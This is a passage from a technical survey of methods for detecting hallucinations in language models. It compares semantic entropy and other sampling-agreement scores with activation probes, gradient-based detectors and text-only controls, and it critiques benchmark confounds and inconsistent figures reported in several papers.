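summed over the groups. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which gives 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30. For the outdated institute director described earlier, where nine samples named Okafor and one named somebody else, the score is a low 0.33.

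The score depends on both the model and the grouping. If the classifier splits the group of six into four and two because of a difference in phrasing, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28, although the model's uncertainty has not increased.

The choice of agreement score can matter more than the margin claimed for an internal method. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several such scores on two 7-billion-parameter models and four question-answering sets. Across the eight combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 for semantic entropy and from 0.61 to 0.75 for SelfCheckGPT. A probe with an AUROC of 0.76 on every combination would therefore always beat SelfCheckGPT but never semantic entropy.

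The order can reverse on models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, drew five samples per question from such models. On the five models for which they could compute it, semantic entropy was close to chance on HotpotQA (0.52 to 0.56) and Natural Questions (0.45 to 0.54). SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.66 and 0.75 there. A variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), and gives loosely related groups less weight, did as well or slightly better, so the samples contained a usable signal. The version of semantic entropy that failed uses token probabilities, and a score built from token probabilities alone did about as badly. After reasoning to an answer, a model may write it with high probability whether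 or not it is right. If a paper on a reasoning model reports only this version of semantic entropy, its baseline is weak.

### Errors that repeat

Every method described so far uses only the pattern of agreement among the samples. If a model answers one question with a popular misconception and another with a well-known fact, each with probability 0.95, all ten samples agree about 60% of the time in both cases, and most of the remaining sets split nine to one. No formula can separate the two cases, because its input is the same, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.95.

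*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) states that agreement can be high and wrong only when a single wrong answer holds most of the probability. If no wrong answer could hold more than half of the total probability of error, any answer with more than half of the overall probability would have to be correct. But if a single systematic mistake can take all of the error probability, no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is correct.

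*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted self-consistent errors, where 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. It tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the errors that remain in larger models are harder to catch by sampling. The experiments used models from 2024 and a moderate amount of randomness, which makes identical samples more likely than a higher setting would.

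Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that when models reason, their wrong answers tend to be the same, and that the spread of errors decides the vote on 2.7 times fewer problems because the models are wrong less often. Both effects reduce how much voting can improve a strong reasoning model, so an internal method may beat voting more easily there than on the older models in most published comparisons.

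A probe might still catch a repeated misconception, if the activations differ between a firmly held error and a firmly held fact.

### A ceiling for self-agreement

When a probe beats semantic entropy, it may be because semantic entropy makes poor use of the samples. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verify when Uncertain* by estimating the best score any method could reach from self-agreement alone.

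For each question, Xue and colleagues drew ten samples at high randomness and used a classifier to rate how strongly each sample implied each of the others, giving a ten-by-ten matrix. Semantic entropy and its relatives each reduce this matrix to a single number, so the best possible method of this kind is the function of the matrix that predicts hallucination most accurately. Xue and colleagues searched for that function by training a small graph neural network, which is suited to pairwise relations, on matrices labelled by whether the model's answer was false. They tested the network on separate samples.

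The experiment used three models, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, on TriviaQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In every setting, the best existing score performed nearly as well as the trained network. The best score varied between settings, though, and some scores had parameters to tune, so a user without labelled validation data may fall further short of the network. Simple scores did well, and one of the consistently strong ones was 1 minus the average rating in the matrix.

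The result is only an estimate of the limit, because a different network or more training data might find a better function, and a better classifier might produce a more informative matrix. The ceiling also covers only agreement between answers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three of four final answers mentioned New York City, but the reasoning behind them diverged and included unsupported claims. Their method, which adds checks on the reasoning to a score for the answers, beat every answer-only baseline in 23 of 24 combinations of reasoning model and test set. It needs no access to the answering model's activations, but it uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to condense the reasoning.

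Xue and colleagues then added a second model. They sampled ten answers from it too, measured how well the two models' answers agreed, and gave both sets of ratings to the network. The estimated ceiling rose clearly, sometimes even when the second model was weaker than the first. A weighted average of agreement within the first model and agreement between the two came close to the new ceiling. To reduce computation, a two-stage version queried the second model only when the first model's agreement was neither high nor low. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC from this version averaged about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Keeping 95% of the gain still required querying the second model for 72% to 87% of questions, so the saving was modest.

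A second model helps only where its errors differ from the first's. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated that error only 9.6% of the time. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question in its legal benchmark, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

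The two percentages measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly, while the legal benchmark's percentage covers only models that had failed. The legal questions also had fixed options, which limit the number of possible wrong answers. Still, the legal result is a warning against treating agreement among several models as independent confirmation, especially when a wrong option is attractive.

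### What sampling costs

Ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one, plus the work of comparing them. The user's wait can grow by much less, because a graphics processor can generate several samples at once. Wang and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 questions. A single answer took 30.9 seconds on average, and the answer plus five extra samples took 43.3 seconds, about 40% longer. A busy server has less spare capacity to run extra samples in parallel, so researchers who claim that a probe is more efficient should specify whether they mean delay or computation.

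Gao and colleagues reduced the computation that repeated sampling requires. Samples for one question often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", so the model's predictions after those words need to be computed only once. Their decoding-memory method stores these predictions and reuses them until a new sample diverges from the stored ones, when it runs the model again. This reuse doesn't change the distribution of the samples, but two further steps change it by making the model less random on tokens that seem unimportant or nearly certain, which keeps the samples identical for longer. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, exact reuse alone skipped 56.9% of the token computations, and all of the steps together skipped 66.8%.

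Gao and colleagues claim a speedup of up to three times, but they measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.8 times across two models and four datasets, and the method needs more memory. AUROC averaged over the agreement scores fell by at most half a point in any setting, though individual scores changed more. They report a largest drop of 2.9 points, but their table shows SelfCheckGPT falling 5 points, from 0.651 to 0.601, on SQuAD with Mistral-7B. Exact reuse is the safer choice for a baseline because it saves most of the computation without altering the samples.

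In 2024, before the decoding-memory method, Kossen and colleagues reduced computation in a different way. They trained a linear probe to predict from one set of activations whether the semantic entropy of ten samples would be high or low. Training requires the samples but no correctness labels. Once trained, the probe needs only a single pass and can make its prediction before the model generates its first token.

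On datasets like those used in training, these semantic entropy probes detected false answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unseen datasets they did better, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC depending on the model. They still performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

In a test that resembles retrieval, Kossen and colleagues added a passage that revealed the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no passages, so it was tracking the model's uncertainty to some extent. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the probe may have used an easier cue. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, which limits the number of possible answers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that recognising such questions accounts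 for much of the high score. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy is also unlikely to flag a repeated misconception, because its training target marks such an error as low risk.

### Where probes come out ahead

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with probes trained to predict correctness, separately for errors that varied between samples and errors that repeated. Each test set combined one type of error with correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

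| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations, same dataset | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy failed on repeated errors largely because of how the test selected them. An error qualified only if all of its samples agreed, which puts its entropy at or near zero. Correct answers could vary, so some had higher entropy than the errors and were rated riskier. The probes' scores are more informative, and they fit the finding in *HACK* that confident errors reduce the performance of probes less than that of certainty-based methods.

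The selection may also have helped the probes, because unusual certainty is itself a sign of error in these sets. On the set where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36, reversing its ranking would give 0.64 without any knowledge of which answers are true. A probe that had learned to detect certainty could have used the same pattern, so part of the probes' score may come from it, although they did better than 0.64. A cleaner test would use only questions on which all samples agree, with both right and wrong answers included. Sampling would score all these answers the same, so any AUROC above 0.5 would reflect information that agreement doesn't provide.

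For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, the probe on its own activations reached 0.825. A probe on a second model, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 0.874 using that model's activations as it processed the same answers. Combining the two probes gave 0.879. Nearly all of the gain came from having a much larger model read the answer, and someone who can run that model could also ask it the question directly.

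Kamat, Blake and Werness tested a wider set of rivals on 11 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, propose a detector based on gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to each of its parameters. It compares a question's gradients with the average gradients for questions that the model had answered correctly or incorrectly. These are the AUROC ranges on TriviaQA:

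| Detector | Correctness labels for training | AUROC, 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Grad Detect, all layers | Yes | 0.81–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | No | 0.74–0.81 |
| Confidence, from token probabilities | No | 0.73–0.79 |
| Activation probe, last layer | Yes | 0.69–0.77 |
| Majority vote, five samples | No | 0.61–0.68 |

The plain activation probe beat five-sample voting on every model, by 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC. But five-sample voting is a weak baseline, because agreement among five samples takes only a few values and many answers tie. The same probe lost to semantic entropy on all 11 models, and also to confidence, which needs neither labels nor extra samples. The paper states that the probe outperforms all output-level methods by 2 to 6 points, but its own AUROC and accuracy tables contradict this. The probe used only the last layer, so a better-tuned one might have won. In Roy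 and colleagues' experiment, output probability similarly beat the best probe on the larger models.

Grad Detect is a stronger case for looking inside the model. It beat ten-sample semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.07 AUROC on every model tested, using one forward and one backward pass. On one 3-billion-parameter model, this took 92 milliseconds, compared with 45 for an ordinary forward pass.

### Labels on one side only

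Unlike semantic entropy, Grad Detect and the correctness probes learn from answers marked right or wrong. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the paper concludes from it.

For a company choosing a detector, comparing one trained on marked answers with a label-free one can be fair. A company that has thousands of marked answers can use them, and the comparison should include the cost of marking as well as the cost of sampling. Label-free methods also need some labels in practice. AUROC can be computed without a threshold, but a working system needs an entropy threshold, and choosing it well takes some marked answers.

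Comparing a trained probe with a label-free agreement score is not a fair test of whether activations contain information missing from the outputs. The probe's advantage could come from its labels, since a trained detector can learn what errors look like in one dataset, such as which topics the model handles badly. A fairer comparison would give the sampling baseline the same labels. Xue and colleagues' graph network uses labels to learn how to interpret agreement, and it barely improved on the best label-free scores. A probe's wide lead over a well-chosen agreement score is therefore unlikely to come from the baseline's lack of labels for interpreting agreement. The lead could still come from what the probe learns about topics, which the network could not learn because its only input was agreement ratings.

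The probe loses some of that advantage when tested on a dataset it was not trained on, and the evidence conflicts on whether it still beats repeated sampling. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, correctness probes did worse on new datasets than semantic entropy probes, which in turn did worse than ten-sample scoring. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, probes moved to a new dataset still beat semantic entropy in five of eight comparisons on errors that vary, and in all eight on repeated errors. Tan and colleagues used newer models and a nonlinear probe. They also trained each probe on the type of error it was tested on, which a working system could not do because it would encounter both types mixed together.

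Changing the dataset doesn't remove cues that the datasets share, such as questions about obscure people being harder in all of them. Grad Detect is especially exposed to this problem because it computes gradients for a fixed reply such as "Sure" and doesn't use the model's actual answer. It can therefore only predict whether the model tends to get a question wrong. The question's wording might also predict that, and none of the paper's six baselines is a classifier trained on the wording.

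## Text-only controls for probes that read internal states

One text-only control is a classifier trained on the wording of a question. Cruder controls use the length of the answer or the type of task.

Probes need text-only controls because a model computes its activations from the text, and most patterns in the text leave some trace in the activations. If a probe and a program that only counts words both reach an AUROC of 0.95 on a benchmark, the benchmark gives no evidence that the activations contain a signal of falsehood. They may still contain one, but showing it would take a different test.

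### What a text control can prove

Two detectors can score equally well while using different cues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe and a text control each catch 80 of 100 hallucinated answers, with equally many false alarms. They might catch the same 80, or they might share only 60 and each catch 20 that the other misses. In the second case, the probe must be using something that the control lacks. Researchers can check for this by combining the two scores and testing whether the combination beats the text control on new data. They can also test the probe only on answers that the control scores the same, such as answers of equal length to the same type of task.

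A probe that scores 0.95 when a word count scores 0.60 could still be relying on vocabulary, so a good control uses as much of the text as it can without knowing the facts. A large language model that reads the answers would be too strong a control, because it can recognise many false statements from its own knowledge.

Textual cues can still be useful to a company that only wants fewer errors. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, length is a warning sign that can be checked without access to activations. The text-only control is needed to test the claim that activations contain information missing from the text, which is the usual reason for using methods that require access to them.

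### A rule that knows only the task

RAGTruth is a test set for faithfulness. It contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 prompts, and human annotators marked the hallucinated parts. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from excerpts, summarising news, and describing a business from a JSON record.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that most models hallucinate far more often when describing businesses. They wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

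The rule's AUROC follows from a simple count. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that the test set for Llama-2-7B has 150 responses per task, and that 123 business descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries contain a hallucination. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12.1%). For a detector with only two possible outputs, AUROC is half of 1 plus the first rate minus the second:

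(1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712.

The main alternative to the rule is ReDeEP, a hallucination detector built for retrieval systems. It measures how strongly certain attention heads focus on the supplied passage and how much the model's feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, change the prediction. It treats low attention to the passage and large changes from the feed-forward layers as signs of hallucination. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is a supervised probe on hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

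| Detector, on Llama-2-7B responses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Task type only | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746 |
| Plain linear probe, best layer | 0.795 |

Most of ReDeEP's score comes from comparing responses across tasks. Within tasks, its token version had an AUROC of 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, the last of which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A pooled AUROC also counts pairs from different tasks, such as a hallucinated business description and a faithful summary, which a detector can rank correctly just by recognising the task. A linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on the last layer recognised the JSON prompts perfectly, so this cue was available to probes, but the result doesn't show that SAPLMA used it.

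The plain linear probe scored 0.795. On the test set reconstructed above, a detector that uses only the task can reach at most about 0.713, so part of the probe's score should come from differences within tasks. The size of that part is unclear. In the paper, the probe scores 0.64 to 0.69 when tested on each task separately, but probes trained and tested on a single task score only 0.56 to 0.60 at the layer that worked best for the pooled data.

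The probes and other trained classifiers transferred poorly to new data. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, they scored between 0.48 and 0.55. When trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth, the plain probe scored 0.45. ReDeEP, which has settings to tune instead of a large classifier to train, was no more robust. On a third dataset, Dolly, with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

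This is a harsh test because the meaning of the labels changed along with the questions. People checked the RAGTruth responses against their sources, while another language model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers. A detector that learned unfaithfulness from one set of labels may therefore have been tested on something different in the other. The SQuAD labels were still learnable, since a probe trained on them reached 0.69.

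Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame RAGTruth, whose creators reported results for each task separately. Later papers pooled them.

### Answer length, and labels that depend on it

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether answer length can detect factual errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets for prompts that included five solved examples. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, and EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary across several sampled answers.

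| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length over ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer did as well as EigenScore, which needs ten samples and access to activations. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may have been measuring mostly length.

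According to the paper's introduction, length can also rival or exceed semantic entropy, but this is only partly true. Semantic entropy had the higher average on both models, and a length measure beat it on only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.705 to 0.698. The best length measures also needed ten samples, so they took about as much computation as semantic entropy. Variation in length is also a crude measure of agreement between samples. The length of a single answer is a control that needs less computation, and its scores of 0.67 to 0.69 set a modest minimum for any probe on these datasets.

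Length can also enter through the labels. Many papers have marked answers with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between an answer and a short reference, and counted scores below 0.3 as hallucinations. Take the reference "Brasília" and the answer "The capital of Brazil is Brasília". One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The score is

2 × (1/6) × 1 / (1/6 + 1) = 2/7, or about 0.29,

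and a correct answer becomes a hallucination because it is a full sentence. With such labels, a detector that measures length will appear to detect falsehood.

When prompts contained no solved examples, the choice of labels changed some results substantially. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, using the lower score as the base, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.782 to 0.712 on average for Mistral, and barely changed for Llama. Another experiment in the paper repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which added length but no new claims. After four repetitions, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on Natural Questions.

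When three human annotators checked 200 answers, they found that 74% of those GPT-4o-mini flagged were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so the difference on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

These experiments used unsupervised detectors, so they don't measure the risk for trained probes. That risk is probably greater, because a trained probe can learn to use length directly from its labels.

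### How much the answer alone gives away

A detector of unfaithful answers should depend on the retrieved passage, since the same answer can be faithful to one passage and not to another. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested whether probes do depend on it. They used teacher forcing, which means feeding the model an answer it didn't write and recording its activations as it processes the text. They gave the model each answer on its own, after the question, and after both the question and the retrieved passage.

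On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe on changes in the hidden states reached an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.97 when the question, passage and answer were all present. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the share of answers that are hallucinated. With the answer alone, the probe kept 80.6% of its lead over that baseline. If half of the answers were hallucinated, for instance, the lead with all three inputs would be 0.47, and the answer-only probe would still score about 0.88.

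The other 19.4% came from adding the question and passage, so the probe was not relying entirely on the answers. On a second dataset, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the false answers, using the answer alone worked nearly as well as using the full input. On TruthfulQA, which has short answers written by people, using the answer alone worked much less well, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. This suggests that answers a model has written to be false are at least partly recognisable by their style.

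The answer-only condition removes the question and passage from the model's input but keeps the probe, so it differs from a text-only control. When a model processes "Napoleon died in 1900" alone, its activations may reflect its knowledge that the claim is false. An answer-only signal can therefore indicate factual error, but it cannot show that the probe checks an answer against its source, as a faithfulness detector in a retrieval system must. A text classifier on the same answers would help separate the effects of style from those of the model's knowledge.

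### Twenty-two detectors and one text control

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared a text control with a much wider range of detectors. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested 11 more models on two of those datasets, using three probes and SelfCheckGPT, which scores agreement between samples.

Four of the datasets pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one, and according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, both answers appear in the prompt. In HaluEval, the best known of the four, ChatGPT wrote the false answers. The remaining two datasets are RAGTruth and HaluBench, a set of answers on several subjects that an automated judge marked as passing or failing.

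The text control compares the words of two answers, giving more weight to rare words. The study tested existing detectors and a new probe called DRIFT, which is a linear classifier on the differences between activations at four upper layers. The table shows selected AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not given | 0.77 |
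| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Probe on activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM, another probe | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The HaluEval column gives reason to doubt other published scores. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for every probe it tried on HaluEval's question-answering part. If word overlap reaches 0.98 on the same data, a score that high is little evidence of an internal signal. DRIFT's results are more direct evidence, since its score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 in a rerun where the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

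On HaluBench, the probes DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 over the 12 models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. Each probe beat SelfCheckGPT by at least 0.17 on every model.

### Problems with the PARALLAX numbers

The formula for the text control is

s = cos( tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref) ),

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer, r_ref is the reference answer, tfidf turns each into a list of weighted word counts, and cos measures how similar the lists are. This gives one number per pair of answers, but AUROC requires a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair received the same number, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Perhaps Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared each answer with the reference instead. In that case a correct answer identical to the reference would match perfectly, and the control would have been using the answer key. It could then score 0.98 even on a dataset whose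 wording gives nothing away. A classifier trained on the answers without references would have been a cleaner control.

The paper also reports two different scores for the control on HaluBench, about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in the results table. The lower score supports the paper's treatment of HaluBench as free of textual shortcuts, but the table is probably right. A separate check lists DRIFT's lead over the control as 0.144, and DRIFT scores 0.915, which puts the control at 0.771. If so, the control beats SelfCheckGPT on HaluBench too, and the probes' large lead over SelfCheckGPT doesn't by itself show that they read anything internal. Their lead of 0.14 over the control is better evidence, if the control is sound.

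The text reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth, but the table also lists scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The 0.78 is for a probe that measures how much activations vary over ten samples. If that score is correct, the probe did quite well on a dataset that the text calls unsolved.

Other scores change from table to table. DRIFT gets 0.55 on a medical dataset in one table and 0.89 in another. A method that trains on deliberately corrupted answers gets both 0.54 and 0.97 on HaluEval. When DRIFT is trained and tested on HaluBench, its score is 0.91 in the main table and 0.80 in the transfer table. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also odd, since a very similar linear probe on several upper layers reached 0.95 on the same dataset. These differences are larger than most margins between methods.

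Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth and HaluBench as sets in which the model responds freely, but the 12 models they tested seem to have read other models' answers. The human labels in RAGTruth belong to responses from six older models, none of which is among the 12, and the study reports one fixed set of 250 passing and 250 failing answers for HaluBench. Reading another model's answer can be informative, as it was when Tan and colleagues used a larger model's activations. However, it tests whether a model recognises an error in text it is given, while most claims about probes concern a model's activations as it makes an error.

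The low RAGTruth scores for DRIFT and SAPLMA are more consistent with the results from Dubanowska and colleagues than they first appear, because the sample in the later study seems to cover only news and question answering. Without the business descriptions, recognising the task does little to help a detector.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels is a common check on a probe, but it is narrower than a text control. The researcher randomly assigns the labels "true" and "false" to the answers, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out answers. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher score means information about the test labels has leaked into training, perhaps because the same answer appears in both sets.

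A score of 0.5 after shuffling doesn't rule out textual shortcuts. If false answers are longer than true ones, shuffling also breaks the link between length and label, so a probe that detects only length passes the check.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a weaker version, shuffling only the test labels without retraining the probe. Any detector then has an average AUROC of about 0.5. In their results, for example, a method that they dismiss as exploiting the benchmark has an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval and an average of 0.50 after shuffling.

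Magata and Shimomura combined label shuffling with a hash-answer control, which, judging by its name, replaces the answer with a meaningless string. They conclude that the answer-only signal comes from the natural wording of the answers rather than from a simple leak. This leaves open whether the signal depends on the style of the wording or its content.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of grammar, instead test how much a probe can memorise. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be a 3 and "runs" always a 7. Because the same words occur in training and testing, a probe with enough capacity can score well by memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy on both may be learning the task itself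 instead of reading an answer that the model has already computed.

A similar test for hallucination could assign a random label to each person or place in a dataset and use the same label in training and testing. A probe that learned these labels easily could also learn which people or places the model tends to get wrong. A good score on the real labels would then be weak evidence that the activations encode whether an individual answer is false.

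The same concern motivates using simple probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues that a linear probe can recover only what the activations already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the label on its own.

### One direction and the case for simple probes

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied how complex a probe needs to be. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied text. The models read true and false answers written by others, and the researchers recorded the activations at the last token.

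The mean shift is the average activation on hallucinated answers minus the average on true ones, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Projecting an answer's activations onto δ gives a risk score that uses one direction out of roughly 4,000. The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| Linear probe, weights unrestricted | 0.928 |
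| CLAP, which learns how to weight the layers | 0.928 |
| Linear probe, large weights penalised | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Average of five linear probes on different layers | 0.954 |

The single direction achieves 74% of the best single-layer linear probe's improvement over chance, and the neural network does no better than the linear probe. Lee and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate designs, none of which beat the linear probe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that classifying by distance to each class's average activation worked as well as trained probes, at about 0.90.

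A proposed complex probe has to beat a well-tuned linear one. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the linear probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957, while averaging five layers added only 0.003 more. If a new architecture beats a carelessly tuned linear probe by two points, the gain may come entirely from the linear probe's poor tuning. Some of the complex methods were designed for answers that the model writes itself, so their poor results here don't show how well they would do in that setting.

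The paper's argument that the direction is necessary is weaker. When Lee and colleagues removed δ from the activations, the probe's score fell to 0.499. But this would happen to any linear probe of the same kind, whatever the data, because removing δ makes the two classes' averages identical in the training set, and the best weights for logistic regression are then all zero.

The fall doesn't mean that the signal lies in one direction, as a small example shows. Suppose each answer has two activations. The first is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Only the first activation differs on average between true and false answers, so δ points along it. A full linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the answers perfectly. Removing δ leaves only the noise, so the probe fails,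 even though the second activation had helped a great deal. The real probes also gain from such combinations, which is why 0.952 exceeds 0.834.

Lee and colleagues report answer length as their text control, which scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Removing its influence changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003, so length does not explain the probe's performance. Vocabulary or style still could, especially on a dataset like HaluEval, where the false answers are machine-written. The probe scored 0.500 with random labels, which rules out a leak, but it could still rely on a shortcut. As further evidence against an artifact, the researchers report that pushing activations along δ made one model less truthful and removing δ made it more truthful, though this test also used TruthfulQA's prewritten answers.

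The direction also differs from dataset to dataset. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, but only 0.12 between datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. Differences in how the datasets were written could also explain the gap, since the same people wrote both halves of TruthfulQA.

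The most serious limit is that, in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 817 TruthfulQA questions, a direction derived from prewritten answers did not detect the model's own mistakes. A probe scored 0.943 on the prewritten answers, but the mean-shift direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself, no better than guessing. A probe trained on generated answers might still work.

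### Evidence that probes can beat the text

Some probes have beaten text baselines stronger than length. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained a linear probe on an observer model, which reads a source and another model's summary of it. The probe reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 0.99 on news articles and scored 0.84 on a purpose-built set of contradictory stories. It beat baselines based on word overlap, matching names, similarity of meaning and attention patterns by 5 to 27 points.

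Probes can also transfer better than they did from RAGTruth to SQuAD. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports that its probes generalised to text from models outside the training data, and matched sampling methods with up to 100 times less computation. The two results are compatible because changing the model that writes the text is an easier test than changing both the task and the labels.

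Word overlap and name matching are still rather weak controls for faithfulness, because a summary can reuse every word of its source and reverse the meaning. A judge model that checks each claim against the source would be a much stronger control.

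## Checking an answer against retrieved text instead of probing the model

A search can help check an answer as well as write it. After the model answers, the system searches for evidence, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the evidence supports the answer. This gives a baseline for detecting hallucinations without using the model's activations. If the system already supplies a passage, the judge can read that instead of searching.

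### Splitting, searching and judging

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so most checkers work claim by claim. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual steps: split the answer into individual facts, check each one against outside knowledge, and combine the results into a score. FActScore, a 2023 checker, measures the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia supports.

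Suppose a model writes of an institute, "Okafor became director in 2015 and doubled its staff." To make the second claim checkable on its own, the splitter must replace "its" with the institute's name. If it inserts the wrong name, the search finds pages about another institute, and the judge may reject a true claim.

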